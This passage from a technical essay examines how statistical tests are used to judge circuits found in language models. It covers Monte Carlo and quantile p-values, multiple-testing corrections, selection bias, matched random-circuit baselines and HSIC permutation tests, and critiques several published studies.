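At B = 100, the error is small: the false-positive rate is 5.9 percent instead of 5. The error becomes serious when the required p-value is very low, because b/B can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with no real effects and 1,000 random shuffles per gene. About 30 genes will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. In circuit research, a permutation test that Shi and colleagues use for one of their criteria also divides by B without adding 1, so it can return a p-value of exactly 0.

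With B null cases, the correct formula never gives a p-value below 1/(B + 1). This minimum is 0.048 for B = 20, 0.0099 for B = 100 and 0.001 for B = 999. A p-value of 0.0099 from 100 random circuits therefore means only that none of them did as well as the candidate. The test is valid for any B, but a small B reduces its power. With 19 null cases, a candidate has to beat all of them to reach 0.05.

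*Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* recommends choosing B, the number of null cases, so that the significance level times B + 1 is a whole number. At the 0.05 level, 19, 99 or 999 null cases give a false positive rate of exactly 5 percent when there are no ties. A larger B also makes the p-value more repeatable. With 99 null cases, the standard error of a p-value near 0.05 is about 0.022, so a result of 0.04 could easily come out as 0.06 with a fresh set. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes about 1,900 null cases, according to a calculation in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a paper on protein structure. This is feasible for small models. Shi and colleagues report that their software can score hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

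The argument about ranks needs more care when the null cases come from shuffling data, because the shuffled datasets rearrange the same observations and so are not independent. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the test is still valid if the permitted shuffles form a mathematical group, which means that every shuffle can be undone by another permitted one and any two in a row are equivalent to a single permitted shuffle. Some researchers have allowed only "balanced" shuffles, which fill each new group with equal numbers of observations from each original group. These shuffles do not form a mathematical group, and they can produce far too many false positives.

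### Beating a fixed share of random circuits

Shi and colleagues ask a different question about random circuits, namely whether the candidate is more faithful than at least a fraction q* of them. Their test treats the candidate as fixed and each random circuit as a contest that it wins or loses. The null hypothesis is that its probability of winning is below q*. At the boundary, where the probability is exactly q*, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution. If the candidate wins w contests out of n, then

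$$p = \sum_{k=w}^{n} \binom{n}{k} (q^*)^k (1-q^*)^{n-k}$$

The test set q* to 0.9 and drew 100 random circuits. Winning 95 comparisons gives a p-value of 0.058 and winning 96 gives 0.024, so the candidate must win at least 96 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Ten draws are far too few, because even a candidate that wins all ten gets a p-value of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A candidate that wins every comparison needs at least 29 draws to reach significance.

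The Monte Carlo test also happens to require 96 wins out of 100 at the 0.05 level, since 5/101 is just under 0.05. The two requirements diverge as the number of draws grows, and with 1,000 draws the quantile test requires about 916 wins and the Monte Carlo test 951. A circuit that beats 93 percent of random circuits will therefore pass the quantile test and fail the Monte Carlo test, and drawing more circuits won't make the tests agree.

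The two p-values measure different things. The Monte Carlo p-value estimates how high the candidate stands in the reference distribution, while the quantile test's p-value measures how strong the evidence is that it stands above the 90th percentile. With 950 wins out of 1,000, the quantile test's p-value is below one in ten million, although one random circuit in 20 does at least as well as the candidate. Reading that p-value as the chance that a random circuit would match the candidate would therefore greatly understate that chance.

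The quantile test suits a claim such as "better than 90 percent of circuits this size", if the paper reports q* with the p-value. Like a cutoff of 90 percent faithfulness, q* is a round number that someone chose, but it is easier to interpret because it refers to a known population of circuits. However, a circuit can beat 90 percent of a weak population without being very faithful.

A failed test is also weak evidence. A circuit that beats 95 percent of all random circuits has only a 44 percent chance of passing, which requires beating at least 96 of 100 sampled circuits. A circuit that beats 99 percent will almost always pass.

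### How large the difference is

A p-value does not measure the gain over the null, which in general is

$$\frac{\text{candidate} - \text{typical null}}{\text{full model} - \text{typical null}}$$

Two circuits for different tasks that both score 87 percent and beat all of their 100 random circuits get the same p-value, 0.0099. But if the median random circuit scores 20 percent on the first task and 80 percent on the second, their gains are 84 and 35 percent. The median usually represents the typical null score better than the mean, because a few random circuits can have extreme scores. If the typical null score is close to the full model's score, the gain is unstable because its denominator is near zero, so it is safer to report the raw scores as well.

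Papers sometimes report the difference in standard deviations of the null scores instead. This measures how cleanly the candidate separates from the null cases, not how much it gains over them. If random circuits average 80 percent with a standard deviation of half a point, a candidate at 83 percent is six standard deviations above them but closes 15 percent of the gap between their average and 100 percent.

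Large multiples of chance can also be unimpressive. Mahale measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 14 percent, about 45 times what one would expect of random circuits with 200 edges. Mahale comments that beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much, which seems right given that two analyses of the same behaviour share so few edges.

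### Testing many components at once

A well-known warning about multiple tests comes from neuroscience. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) for a change in signal while the photographs were shown. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the fish's brain cavity. About eight would be expected by chance alone. After the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a relaxed level of 0.25.

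In a longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues also criticise researchers for guarding against chance results with a stricter but fixed cutoff. Researchers applied the same cutoffs to 15,000 voxels as to 45,000, though no single value can be right for both.

Testing a circuit edge by edge raises the same problem. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false positive across the family at or below that level. For 100 edges and a family-wide level of 0.05, each edge needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. The smallest possible p-value with B null draws is 1/(B + 1), so each edge needs at least 1,999 draws. With exactly 1,999, an edge fails if even one null draw matches or beats it, while 9,999 draws allow up to four. Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take about 650,000 null draws per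 edge.

The total computation can be much lower than these figures suggest. If every edge has the same null hypothesis, the tests can all share one pool of null scores, because the Bonferroni correction does not require them to be independent. Shi and colleagues did this when they looked for unnecessary edges, using a pool of up to 10,000 random edges per circuit.

A looser standard controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen rate. The first k results pass. Suppose 20 of 100 edges beat all of their 99 null cases, giving each a p-value of 0.01. At a rate of 0.05, the limit for the 20th edge is 20/100 × 0.05 = 0.01, so all 20 pass, whereas none would pass under Bonferroni.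 The looser standard makes sense for a shortlist of edges to investigate further, but Bonferroni is better if an explanation depends on every edge in it being real.

The number of tests includes unreported ones. A researcher who tries five circuit sizes, three kinds of ablation and two metrics, and reports the best result, has run 30 tests. A Bonferroni correction then requires a p-value of 0.0017 and at least 599 null cases. A single circuit with one score, both chosen in advance, needs no correction.

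### Candidates found by search

Bennett and colleagues distinguish the problem of multiple tests from the problem of selecting something for its high score and then reporting that score. Noise that helped it get selected also inflates the reported score. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse, and they call selecting and testing on the same data double dipping.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated this problem in 2,000 datasets. In each one they measured a set of candidates with some noise, picked the one with the highest measurement and calculated an ordinary 90 percent confidence interval for its true value. Selection makes this interval least reliable when the signal is weak. The interval contained the true value less than 1 percent of the time when there was no real signal, but 89 percent of the time when the signal was strong,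 because the best candidate then nearly always had the highest measurement.

A Bonferroni correction over all the candidates helps only partly. In a simulation where one candidate was better than the rest, the corrected 90 percent intervals were right 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when the wrong candidate had won. The correction is also impractical for circuits, because there are more than 10^1,900 ways to choose 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small.

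Suppose a search scores 200 random circuits and returns the best one, and a researcher compares it with 100 new random circuits on the same prompts. The returned circuit outscores all 100 whenever the best of the 300 circuits is among the 200 the search tried, which happens two times out of three. Its p-value is below 0.05 in 99.6 percent of cases, even though the search used no information about the model's mechanism except the score.

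Part of the winner's advantage may be luck with particular prompts. Researchers can remove that part by scoring the circuit on held-out data, meaning prompts that the search did not use. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) calls this kind of data splitting the oldest and simplest solution to the same problem in particle physics, where researchers look for a signal at many possible masses and test the most promising one. Splitting usually leaves less data for each half, but this is hardly a problem for tasks like IOI, because researchers can generate new prompts from templates. However, putting new names in old templates only removes luck with the names.

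The rest of the advantage may be real but uninteresting, because some random circuits happen to contain useful edges, and the best of 200 will often beat most others on new prompts too. Testing whether a candidate is better than what its search would find anyway requires running the same search for each null case. Here, each null case would be the best of 200 random circuits, so 99 null cases would take 19,800 evaluations.

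With gradient attribution, the researcher can instead repeat the search on a randomised model or on shuffled labels and score the resulting circuit. Researchers who use a trained alignment map must likewise train a new map for every null case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library that combines thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms and matched baselines in one workflow, should make these repeats easier. Researchers can still legitimately compare a searched circuit with unsearched random ones on held-out prompts, but this supports only the claim that the circuit is better than most circuits of its size, which should be true of the result of any competent search.

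Selection can still bias a test on held-out data, as Liga and colleagues found with their moral heads. Any two sets of prompts divide their effects among the heads somewhat differently. In Llama-3.2-1B, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on other judgments with the same wording. Heads chosen for their large share on moral pairs will therefore tend to have a larger share on new moral pairs too, even if they do not respond to moral content. To account for this, the team also picked heads on the non-moral pairs and measured how much larger their share was on non-moral pairs than on moral ones. Only a larger difference for the heads picked on moral pairs would be evidence of moral heads.

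All of these corrections require knowing how large the search was. *The random analyst* (2026) points out that automated and agentic systems can now try many more analyses with little effort, so the search behind a reported circuit may be much larger than the paper suggests. Researchers can limit this problem by writing down their plan first. Liga and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, the heads they would test and the meaning of each possible result before running any model on the new pairs. Mahale also drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each outcome.

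## Random circuits from the same model

Comparing a candidate circuit with random ones tests whether its score depends on which edges it contains or only on how many. But there are many ways to draw a random circuit, and some produce sets of edges that could hardly score well in any model.

### Drawing circuits that reach the output

The simplest method is to pick k edges uniformly from the whole graph, but this works badly for small circuits. Only 157 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges lead into the output. If a random set contains none of them, the output receives only stored values from the corrupted prompt, and the set's normalised faithfulness is exactly 0. This happens in about 91 percent of draws with 20 edges, 38 percent with 200 and just under 1 percent with 1,000.

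Even in a set that reaches the output, many edges can have no effect. This happens to an edge into a head when no circuit edge leads out of that head. It also happens to an edge out of a head when no circuit edge leads in, because the head's output is then the same as on the corrupted prompt, which is what the edge would carry outside the circuit. So a candidate whose edges all lie on paths from input to output can beat uniform draws simply because it is connected.

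Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by building each random circuit out of complete paths:

1. Start with an empty circuit.
2. Begin at the input, follow a randomly chosen outgoing edge to the next node, and repeat until the path reaches the output.
3. Add the path's edges to the circuit, ignoring any that it already contains.
4. Draw more paths until the circuit has at least k edges.

Random walks have their own bias. In GPT-2 small, every node before the last layer has 37 edges into the last layer (three for each of its 12 heads and one for its MLP) and one edge straight to the output. If each step picks uniformly among the outgoing edges, 37 out of 38 paths pass through the last layer, and edges there appear in random circuits much more often than most others. The meaning of "more faithful than 90 percent of random circuits" therefore depends on how the circuits were drawn, and a paper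 should report the method.

A connected path can also carry little information. Each head has three edges from every earlier node because the graph separates its query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies. If a path enters a head only through the query, the head may read from different positions, but what it copies still comes from the corrupted prompt. Researchers who study whole heads can avoid these complications by sampling heads instead of edges and keeping all their connections, provided they treat the candidate the same way.

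### Matching the draws to the candidate

Random circuits should at least match the candidate in size, which can be measured in several ways. The IOI circuit contains 18 percent of GPT-2 small's heads but only 1.1 percent of its pairs of head and token position, so random circuits matched by heads can be very different from those matched by pairs. Shi and colleagues list sensitivity to the measure of size among the limitations of their tests.

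The next thing to match is usually the layer. Heads in some layers affect the output more than others whatever the task, so a candidate circuit from those layers has an advantage over heads chosen at random from the whole model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, controls for this in a task that requires copying the last word of a repeated four-word sequence. Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell, and selected the five heads with the largest effects. On prompts not used for the selection, removing these heads reduced the log-probability by an average of 0.412.

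Three of the five heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11. A layer-matched draw therefore takes three of the nine other heads in layer 0 and one of the 11 others in each of layers 1 and 11. Huang requires the draw to exclude the candidates themselves. It must also be without replacement, since otherwise one strong head could be drawn in place of several candidates.

| Heads drawn (1,000 draws each) | Average effect | 5th to 95th percentile |
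|---|---|---|
| Any five heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched, candidates excluded | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No draw of either kind reached 0.412, so both p-values are 0.001. Layer matching raised the average effect by three quarters. The real difference is larger, because about one unmatched draw in six contains at least one of the candidates, and the candidates account for roughly half of the unmatched average of 0.029. But the 95th percentile fell slightly under layer matching, probably because the excluded candidates had produced some of the highest unmatched scores. Matching can therefore raise the typical null score without making the test harder to pass, since passing depends on the upper tail.

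Layer matching can make the null much easier to beat. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They chose 12 sets of 100 heads, each with a different variant of a method that selects heads by how strongly they attend to the relevant part of an image. To test a set, they forced its heads to attend to the part of the image that shows the correct answer, then to a part that shows a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer. One set scored 0.102, compared with an average of 0.084 for layer-matched random sets and 0.331 for random sets from any layer. A researcher who reported only the layer-matched comparison would miss that heads in other layers steer the answer better.

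Matching by component type controls for the difference between attention heads and MLPs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* examines how models choose between living and non-living nouns, and found that the most important components were mostly MLPs. Random edges would mostly connect heads to other heads, so the study matched its random edges to the circuit's by edge type and layer "where possible". An exact match does not always exist. For example, only one edge leads from the input to the first-layer MLP, and the study found it to be among the most important.

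The strictest of these options is to match by attribution rank, drawing the null edges from those that the search ranked just below the candidate's. These edges also rank as important under the search method, so if the candidate still scores much higher, the result cannot be due merely to avoiding edges that do nothing.

A single random draw is not enough, however closely it is matched. In Kadir and Sonntag's steering test, individual layer-matched sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier papers on such heads each relied on a single random set. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how misleading one draw can be. In the language model Pythia 1B, ablating one layer-matched random set of heads raised the measured score from 4.05 to 36.05 percent, but eight further draws averaged 8.02 percent and none exceeded 28.30 percent. In another model, OLMo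 1B, the draws hardly differed, so any one of them would have been representative, but a researcher can only learn that by drawing several.

### Sufficiency against larger and larger random circuits

Shi and colleagues have made the most thorough use of random circuits so far, testing six circuits from the literature. Two belong to small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The other four come from trained models: IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, induction in a two-layer model, and docstring completion in a four-layer model. In the docstring task, the model predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

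Their sufficiency test applies the quantile test to faithfulness, measured as the squared gap between the circuit's score and the model's. They used 100 random circuits, set q* to 0.9, and varied the size of the random circuits. The test is easiest when the random circuits are the same size as the candidate and harder with larger ones, because those contain more of the model.

The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when the random circuits had 90 percent of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with up to 30 percent of the edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness of all four circuits is not due to chance.

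This does not make the IOI circuit three times as good as the induction circuit, because a random circuit is more likely to miss part of a large candidate than part of a small one. If a random circuit contains 90 percent of the edges, drawn uniformly, the probability that it includes all m of a candidate's edges is about 0.9^m, which is 35 percent for 10 edges and 0.5 percent for 50. Randomly deleting 10 percent of the edges is therefore more likely to damage a behaviour that needs many edges. The docstring and induction circuits are small, so large random circuits are more likely to contain them whole.

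These probabilities also limit how high the researcher can set q*. Let η be the share of random circuits that contain the entire candidate. If the candidate is right, those circuits should be about as faithful as it is, so it can be expected to beat only the remaining fraction, 1 − η. Shi and colleagues therefore treat 1 − η as the upper limit for q*.

Suppose η is 20 percent and the candidate circuit is perfectly correct. It beats every random circuit that lacks at least one of its edges, and small differences decide its comparisons with the rest. Even if it wins half of those, its winning rate is only 90 percent. With 100 draws and q* at 0.9, it would pass about 2 percent of the time. Such a failure would reflect the choice of q* rather than a fault in the circuit. When the random circuits have exactly as many edges as the candidate, η is practically zero, because the only circuit of that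 size containing the candidate is the candidate itself.

If a behaviour depends on one particular circuit, random circuits should be as faithful as the candidate only when they contain it. Comparing the share of random circuits that are as faithful as the candidate with the share that contain it is therefore more informative than a pass-or-fail test. Shi and colleagues plotted both shares against the size of the random circuits and found that the curves broadly correspond. The induction and docstring circuits had similar results against random circuits, but random circuits did not contain them equally often. Shi and colleagues infer from this difference that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal. Random circuits that do well without containing the candidate are a sign that the model has other ways to produce the behaviour, or that the candidate includes edges it doesn't need.

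### Removing the circuit instead of isolating it

Shi and colleagues also used random circuits to test whether removing the candidate damages the model's behaviour more than removing a random circuit of the same size, which they call partial necessity. They drew some random circuits from the candidate's complement, which contains none of its edges, and others from the whole model.

All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the complement, which shows that their edges matter more to the task than edges outside them. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed. One explanation Shi and colleagues offer for such results is that random circuits drawn from the whole model can contain some of the candidate's edges, and if all of those edges are essential, removing a few does about as much damage as removing them all. If so, failing against the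 whole model doesn't show that the circuit is unimportant, so it is useful to report results for both pools.

They then tried larger random circuits to find out how much of the model they had to remove to do as much damage as removing the candidate circuit. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, no amount was enough, because removing either one made the model less faithful than removing everything.

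This happened only with token replacement, in which the stored values come from a partner prompt with the key tokens changed, so removing everything is the same as running the model on that prompt. In Shi and colleagues' IOI data, the partner prompt contains three unrelated names, so the model should have little preference between "Mary" and "John". When only the circuit is removed, the remaining components still respond to the original prompt, and the resulting mixture can be further from the original behaviour than if everything were removed. For example, if Mary's logit exceeds John's by 3.5 in the full model, by 0 on the partner prompt, and by −1 with only the circuit removed, the squared gap is 12.25 for removing everything and 20.25 for removing only the circuit.

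With zero ablation the anomaly disappeared, and the candidate's advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew, as expected. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with token replacement. A simple precaution is to report the damage from ablating the whole model on the same scale. If removing the candidate does more damage than that, part of the effect comes from mixing two prompts, and a comparison with random circuits won't separate that part from the effect of losing the mechanism.

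### Later studies and what their designs allow

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, used the sufficiency test to support a new search method. The method separates the part of each activation that comes from a chosen component from the rest, then carries both parts forward through the network to measure the component's influence. The resulting circuits are made of attention heads, and the random circuits are made of heads drawn from the whole model. They report that their circuits are "80% more faithful" than random circuits with up to about 60 percent of the model's heads for IOI and greater-than, and up to 80 percent for docstring.

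The 80 percent is q*, so the claim is that a candidate beats at least 80 percent of random circuits, regardless of how much more faithful it is. The paper seems to have drawn only ten random circuits at each size. Even a candidate that beats all ten has a p-value of 0.8^10, or 0.107, so no result could have been significant at the 0.05 level without at least 14 draws. Ten wins out of ten would still show, with 95 percent confidence, that the candidate beats at least about 74 percent of random circuits. But Hsu and colleagues also picked the most faithful of several versions of each circuit for this comparison, and the 74 percent figure doesn't account for that choice.

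*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used more demanding comparisons. It ranked the edges in four models by attribution, ablated the top 20 and measured how much faithfulness remained. It then did the same with nine adjacent 20-edge bands from ranks 21 to 200 (21 to 40, 41 to 60 and so on) and with 100 random 20-edge samples from the same range. The table shows the faithfulness left after each ablation, so lower numbers mean more damage.

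| Model | Top 20 edges | Most damaging rank band | Most damaging of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The p-value for the top 20 edges against the random samples is 1/101 in every model, but the sizes of the differences are more informative. The top 20 edges destroyed nearly all of the behaviour, while no other set destroyed half. Any competent attribution method should put the most damaging edges in the top 20, but that does not guarantee such a large gap. The rank bands were a harder comparison than the random samples in all four models, presumably because the strongest band keeps together important edges that a random sample would mix with weaker ones.

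The study calls the 100 samples disjoint, but that can only mean that they share no edges with the top 20, because a pool of 180 edges has room for only nine non-overlapping sets of 20. Overlap does not invalidate the test, since each sample is still an independent draw from the pool. The choice of pool matters more for the interpretation, because the smallest of the study's circuits has 1,342 edges, so the edges ranked 21 to 200 belong to the animacy circuit too. The comparison shows that the circuit has a small core that matters much more than the edges ranked just below it. It doesn't compare the whole circuit with anything outside it. For that, the study relied on the draws matched by type and layer.

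In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small. For each behaviour, gradient attribution first reduced the graph to 3,000 edges, and the agent then removed more. Its circuits for seven new behaviours had between 480 and 1,175 edges. Khadka replaced each circuit with a random subgraph of the same size, and the random subgraphs had a faithfulness of 0.00 for all seven.

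Khadka gives one figure for each behaviour and does not state how many subgraphs were drawn or where their edges came from. If the edges came from the whole model, the zeros mainly show that most edges in GPT-2 small are irrelevant to a given behaviour, which the attribution step had already established. A test of what the agent contributed would have to draw subgraphs from the 3,000 edges the agent was given. That test would be much harder to pass, since Khadka notes that any large enough part of this pool reaches the target faithfulness.

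Two other results in the same paper bear more directly on the agent. Khadka compared the agent's circuits with equally large sets of the highest-ranked edges, and the agent's were at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours. Those sets left out 30 to 50 percent of the agent's edges. If the agent had picked k edges at random from the pool, the expected share would be 1 − k/3,000, or 63 to 85 percent at these circuit sizes. So the agent mostly followed the attribution ranking but departed from it often enough to make a difference. A comparison with random edges from the whole model could not have shown either.

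### Whether random circuits are too easy to beat

The common objection to this null is that almost any circuit chosen with some knowledge of the model will beat it, and there is good evidence for this. For example, all 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested outscored all 100 of their random edge sets. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that contain 90 percent of the model's edges, but fail all three of the stricter tests that Shi and colleagues derive from the properties of an ideal circuit.

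Random circuits can also score so low that they add nothing to the usual baseline. In the animacy study, circuits with a faithfulness of 86 to 92 percent exceeded random edges by 86 to 94 percentage points, so the random edges must have scored about zero, the same as the fully ablated model. Part of the reason is that a behaviour may depend on a few edges that random draws seldom include. The GPT-2 small circuit in that study has about 12 percent of the model's connections, so an unmatched random set of the same size has about a 12 percent chance of containing any particular edge and about a 1 percent chance of containing any particular two. A researcher could make the null stronger by keeping the few most important edges in every random circuit and drawing only the rest at random. This would test the rest of the candidate circuit, which is often the part in doubt.

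Matching partly answers the objection, because some published claims fail against matched random draws. None of the 12 head sets in Kadir and Sonntag's study steered the model's answers significantly better than layer-matched random sets, and the lowest p-value was 0.14. The heads had seemed special because forcing them to attend to part of an image changes the answer, but forcing many other heads to do so also changes it.

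The same study shows that some sets do pass a comparison with matched random sets. Kadir and Sonntag blocked each set's heads from attending to the image. For two of the 12 sets, this reduced the model's accuracy on image questions more than blocking any of 250 layer-matched random sets did, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. The effect remained when they matched the random sets by how much their heads attend to images. They needed 250 draws because they were testing 12 sets. After correction for 12 tests, the lowest possible p-value is 0.57 with 20 draws and 0.048 with 250.

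But matching random heads on layer, type or rank does not test whether a circuit is specific to its task. Huang's five heads beat all 2,000 random sets, matched and unmatched, on the copying task. Huang then subtracted the damage that the same heads did to an unrelated arithmetic task. The difference was 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). A larger rerun, planned in advance, gave 0.056 (p = 0.274). Much of the heads' importance may therefore be general, which is plausible because four of the five are in the first two layers.

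There is also a limit to how closely random circuits can be matched to the candidate. Huang's layer-matched draws had 10,164 possible sets, but if the candidate heads had included seven of the 12 in a layer, the remaining five could not have replaced them. When draws are matched by rank, the edges ranked just below the candidate's may belong to the same mechanism, so a candidate that fails to beat them may simply have been cut off at an arbitrary point in the ranking. It is therefore better to report the typical score under several nulls, ranging from any set with the same number of edges to near neighbours in the ranking. If a circuit scores 87 percent and its random counterparts score 0 percent when matched by size, 30 percent when matched by layer and type, and 80 percent when matched by rank, most of its score comes from being in the right region of the model and little from the exact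 choice of edges.

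## Permutation tests and tests of ideal properties

A permutation test makes its null cases by shuffling data, so it needs no other circuits. Suppose a researcher removes a circuit, then scores the remaining model and the full model on the same 50 prompts. If the two lists of scores are unrelated, pairing them by prompt is no different from pairing them at random. The researcher can therefore build a reference distribution by repeatedly shuffling one list and measuring the relationship between the two. If the original pairing shows a stronger relationship than nearly all the shuffled ones, the scores are probably related.

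### Exchangeability

The test relies on exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, the original dataset and its shuffled versions are equally likely to occur in any order. Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz (2020), in *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC*, show that the rank argument behind the Monte Carlo p-value then holds for shuffled data. Their proof works for any measure of relationship but assumes that the data points are independent of one another.

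Prompts built from templates often break this assumption. Suppose 200 IOI prompts consist of 10 templates with 20 pairs of names each, and both scores depend almost entirely on the template. The data then contain only about 10 independent observations. The correlation between two unrelated quantities over 10 templates has a standard deviation of about 0.33, but shuffling all 200 prompts individually gives correlations with a standard deviation of only 0.07. A test at the 0.05 level would therefore have a false positive rate of about 70 percent.

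The remedy is to shuffle whole templates, keeping each template's 20 scores together. Shuffling only within templates is also valid, but it instead tests whether the scores are related among prompts with the same wording.

### Independence after removing the circuit

Shi and colleagues apply a permutation test to an ideal property of circuits. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, then removing it should leave a model whose score on the task is unrelated to the full model's. Their independence test takes this as its null hypothesis:

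1. Remove the circuit and score the remainder on every input.
2. Score the full model on the same inputs.
3. Measure how strongly the two lists of scores depend on each other.
4. Shuffle the full model's scores among the inputs, measure the dependence again, and repeat.
5. Take the share of shuffles with a stronger dependence than the original as the p-value.

The measure in step 3 is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). An ordinary correlation detects only linear relationships, so it can be zero even when one score helps to predict the other, for example if the remainder scores well whenever the full model scores either very high or very low. HSIC detects such patterns because it compares similarities between inputs instead of the scores themselves.

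For each pair of inputs i and j, let k_ij be the similarity of the full model's two scores and l_ij the similarity of the remainder's. A common choice for scores a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/σ²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. The researcher then centres each table of similarities by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average. With centred values marked by a tilde, and n inputs,

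$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde{k}_{ij}\,\tilde{l}_{ij}$$

The result is large when inputs with similar scores in one list also tend to have similar scores in the other. With the similarity function above, the true value is zero only if the two scores are independent. Even when they are independent, an estimate from limited data is usually a little above zero. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) explains that the estimate's distribution under independence is intractable, so researchers usually approximate it by shuffling one of the lists.

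The induction circuit passed the test with a p-value of 0.669, while IOI and docstring both failed with 0.01. Greater-than also failed. Shi and colleagues report its p-value as 0.000 because no shuffle beat the original and their algorithm leaves out the added 1, but including the 1 would not change the verdict.

More seriously, the printed algorithm ignores ties. A compiled model answers every input correctly, so its score should hardly vary. If the score does not vary at all, every shuffle gives the same HSIC as the original, so no shuffle exceeds it, the p-value is 0, and a perfect circuit would fail the test. The paper reports 1.000 for both compiled circuits, which is what counting ties would give, so the software probably differs from the printed algorithm. Anyone who reimplements the test should count ties, as Rindt and colleagues do.

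Failing the test does not show that the rest of the model can still do the task. For example, GPT-2 small may assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in almost any sentence. If this bias remains after the circuit is removed, it will raise both scores on the same prompts, and the test will detect a dependence unrelated to finding the indirect object. Shuffling only among prompts with the same two names would control for this.

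Passing the independence test does not show that the circuit is right, either. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind a model's answers to individual prompts, found that the remainder had low, near-random faithfulness even when the circuit itself reproduced the model poorly. This can happen because breaking any essential part of a mechanism is enough to stop it working. The test also gets easier to pass as the circuit grows. A circuit that contains the whole model should always pass, at least under zero ablation, because the empty remainder gives the same output for every input. Shi and colleagues therefore need the other two tests as well.

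### Equivalence with the full model

Their equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model on the same input. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. The null hypothesis is

$$\left|\,P(\text{circuit beats model}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon$$

with ε set to 0.1, so a circuit fails if the data show that its winning rate lies outside the range from 40 to 60 percent. All four circuits from trained models failed. The induction circuit beat the model on 3 percent of inputs, greater-than on 7, docstring on 10 and IOI on 24.

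These rates are low, but they measure only how often the circuit falls short, not by how much. A circuit that is always 0.01 below the model's logit difference wins 0 percent of the time and fails, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest wins half the time and passes. Ties are also a problem, because a circuit identical to the model never beats it and so would fail by the formula. Shi and colleagues count the compiled circuits as passing without running the test, since these circuits' scores equal the model's by design.

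### Minimality and inflated circuits

An ideal circuit also contains no unnecessary edges. To test an edge, Shi and colleagues remove it from the circuit and measure the average absolute change in the score. They cannot tell in advance which edges are useless, so they add a random path from input to output, which they assume does nothing for the task. They then remove one of the added edges from this "inflated circuit". Repeating this 1,000 times, or 10,000 for IOI and greater-than, gives a reference distribution for the change caused by removing a useless edge.

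An edge meets the threshold if removing it changes the score more than removing one of these random edges does in at least 90 percent of comparisons. The test declares an edge unnecessary if the data show, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges, that it falls below this threshold. The circuit fails if the test declares any edge unnecessary.

The IOI and greater-than circuits failed. In a follow-up, Shi and colleagues measured by how much, removing edges one at a time, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the IOI circuit, without reducing faithfulness. These figures are more useful than the verdict, because a circuit fails whether one edge in a thousand is superfluous or half of them are.

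The induction circuit passed. The paper contradicts itself on the docstring circuit. The main text and the results table list it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones and that only the induction and compiled circuits pass. Under the stated rule, these accounts cannot both be true, so the docstring result should not be cited as a pass. The caption of the same table is also wrong. It defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis and a cross as a retained one, but the induction circuit has a tick for independence, where its p-value was 0.669. A tick means that the circuit passed, and in all three tests a circuit passes when the null hypothesis is not rejected.

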